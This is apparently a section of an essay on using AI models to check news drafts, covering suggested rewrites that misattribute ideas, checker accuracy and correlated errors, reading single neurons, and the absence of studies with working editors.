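The ethics tool's suggested rewrites were riskier than its comments. One editor objected to a rewrite that attributed an idea to experts, because nothing in the article showed that experts had suggested it. The student interface let users insert such a rewrite with one click. It would be safer for a checking model to point out problems and leave the rewriting to people.

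Models have improved a great deal since 2024, and a current one could probably check a draft for accuracy if it had the source. GPT-5.5 did a similar job for Xia and colleagues, and its labels matched human ones for 94 per cent of sentences. If its mistakes were independent, about 46 per cent of ten-sentence drafts would contain at least one wrong label:

1 − 0.94¹⁰ ≈ 0.46

This is good enough to help an editor decide where to look first, but it does not justify publishing whatever the checker passes. The checker also has to test whether claims are true. Hagar and colleagues had a model score each search report before the final step, but only for relevance and coverage, so a thorough report full of false claims could have passed.

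Two models may also make the same error, a possibility the *Dagbladet* quiz maker could not rule out by comparing two AI systems. They have probably learned from much of the same text, so both may give the same wrong year for the library's opening. The risk is smaller if the checker has the transcript and must copy out the sentence that supports each claim. Software can confirm that the sentence is in the transcript, and the editor can then judge whether it supports the draft.

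### Reading single neurons

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a network represent. A neuron is a unit that produces one number for each word fragment, and researchers study it by collecting texts that make this number unusually high or low. The standard view is that many neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated concepts, which makes a single number hard to interpret. Researchers have therefore built additional networks to separate the mixtures, although common scoring methods do not always distinguish the results for a trained model from those for a model with random settings.

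Even if researchers could read every neuron reliably, an editor would still need the meeting transcript to check a reported vote. Suppose a researcher finds a neuron that responds to vote results. It would be just as active when the model writes "6–3" as when it writes "7–2". Even a complete account of why the model wrote "7–2" would not show what the vote at the meeting was.

Such research could be more useful for labels and filters, where the fault may lie in the model's general behavior. An engineer might discover that a political classifier relies on a neuron that responds to Donald Trump's name, or that a news filter responds to bad grammar. Feature attribution also works best for this kind of debugging, but research on the model's internals might find faults that scores for individual words miss. The developer would have to do this work, or a newsroom with its own open model and a specialist,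 and few newsrooms have either.

As of early December 2026, no published study seems to have given working editors AI-written drafts with confidence marks, source links or readings of the model's internal activity, and then counted the errors the editors caught. The closest studies are the *syntaktis* trial, in which two editors only rated the tool's comments, and the experiment in which tabloid journalists saw a classifier's confidence in its classification of a whole article.

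An experiment with planted errors could compare these tools if it placed some errors in sentences the tool leaves unmarked and others in claims that link to a real passage. The experiments with students suggest that people are most likely to miss these errors.
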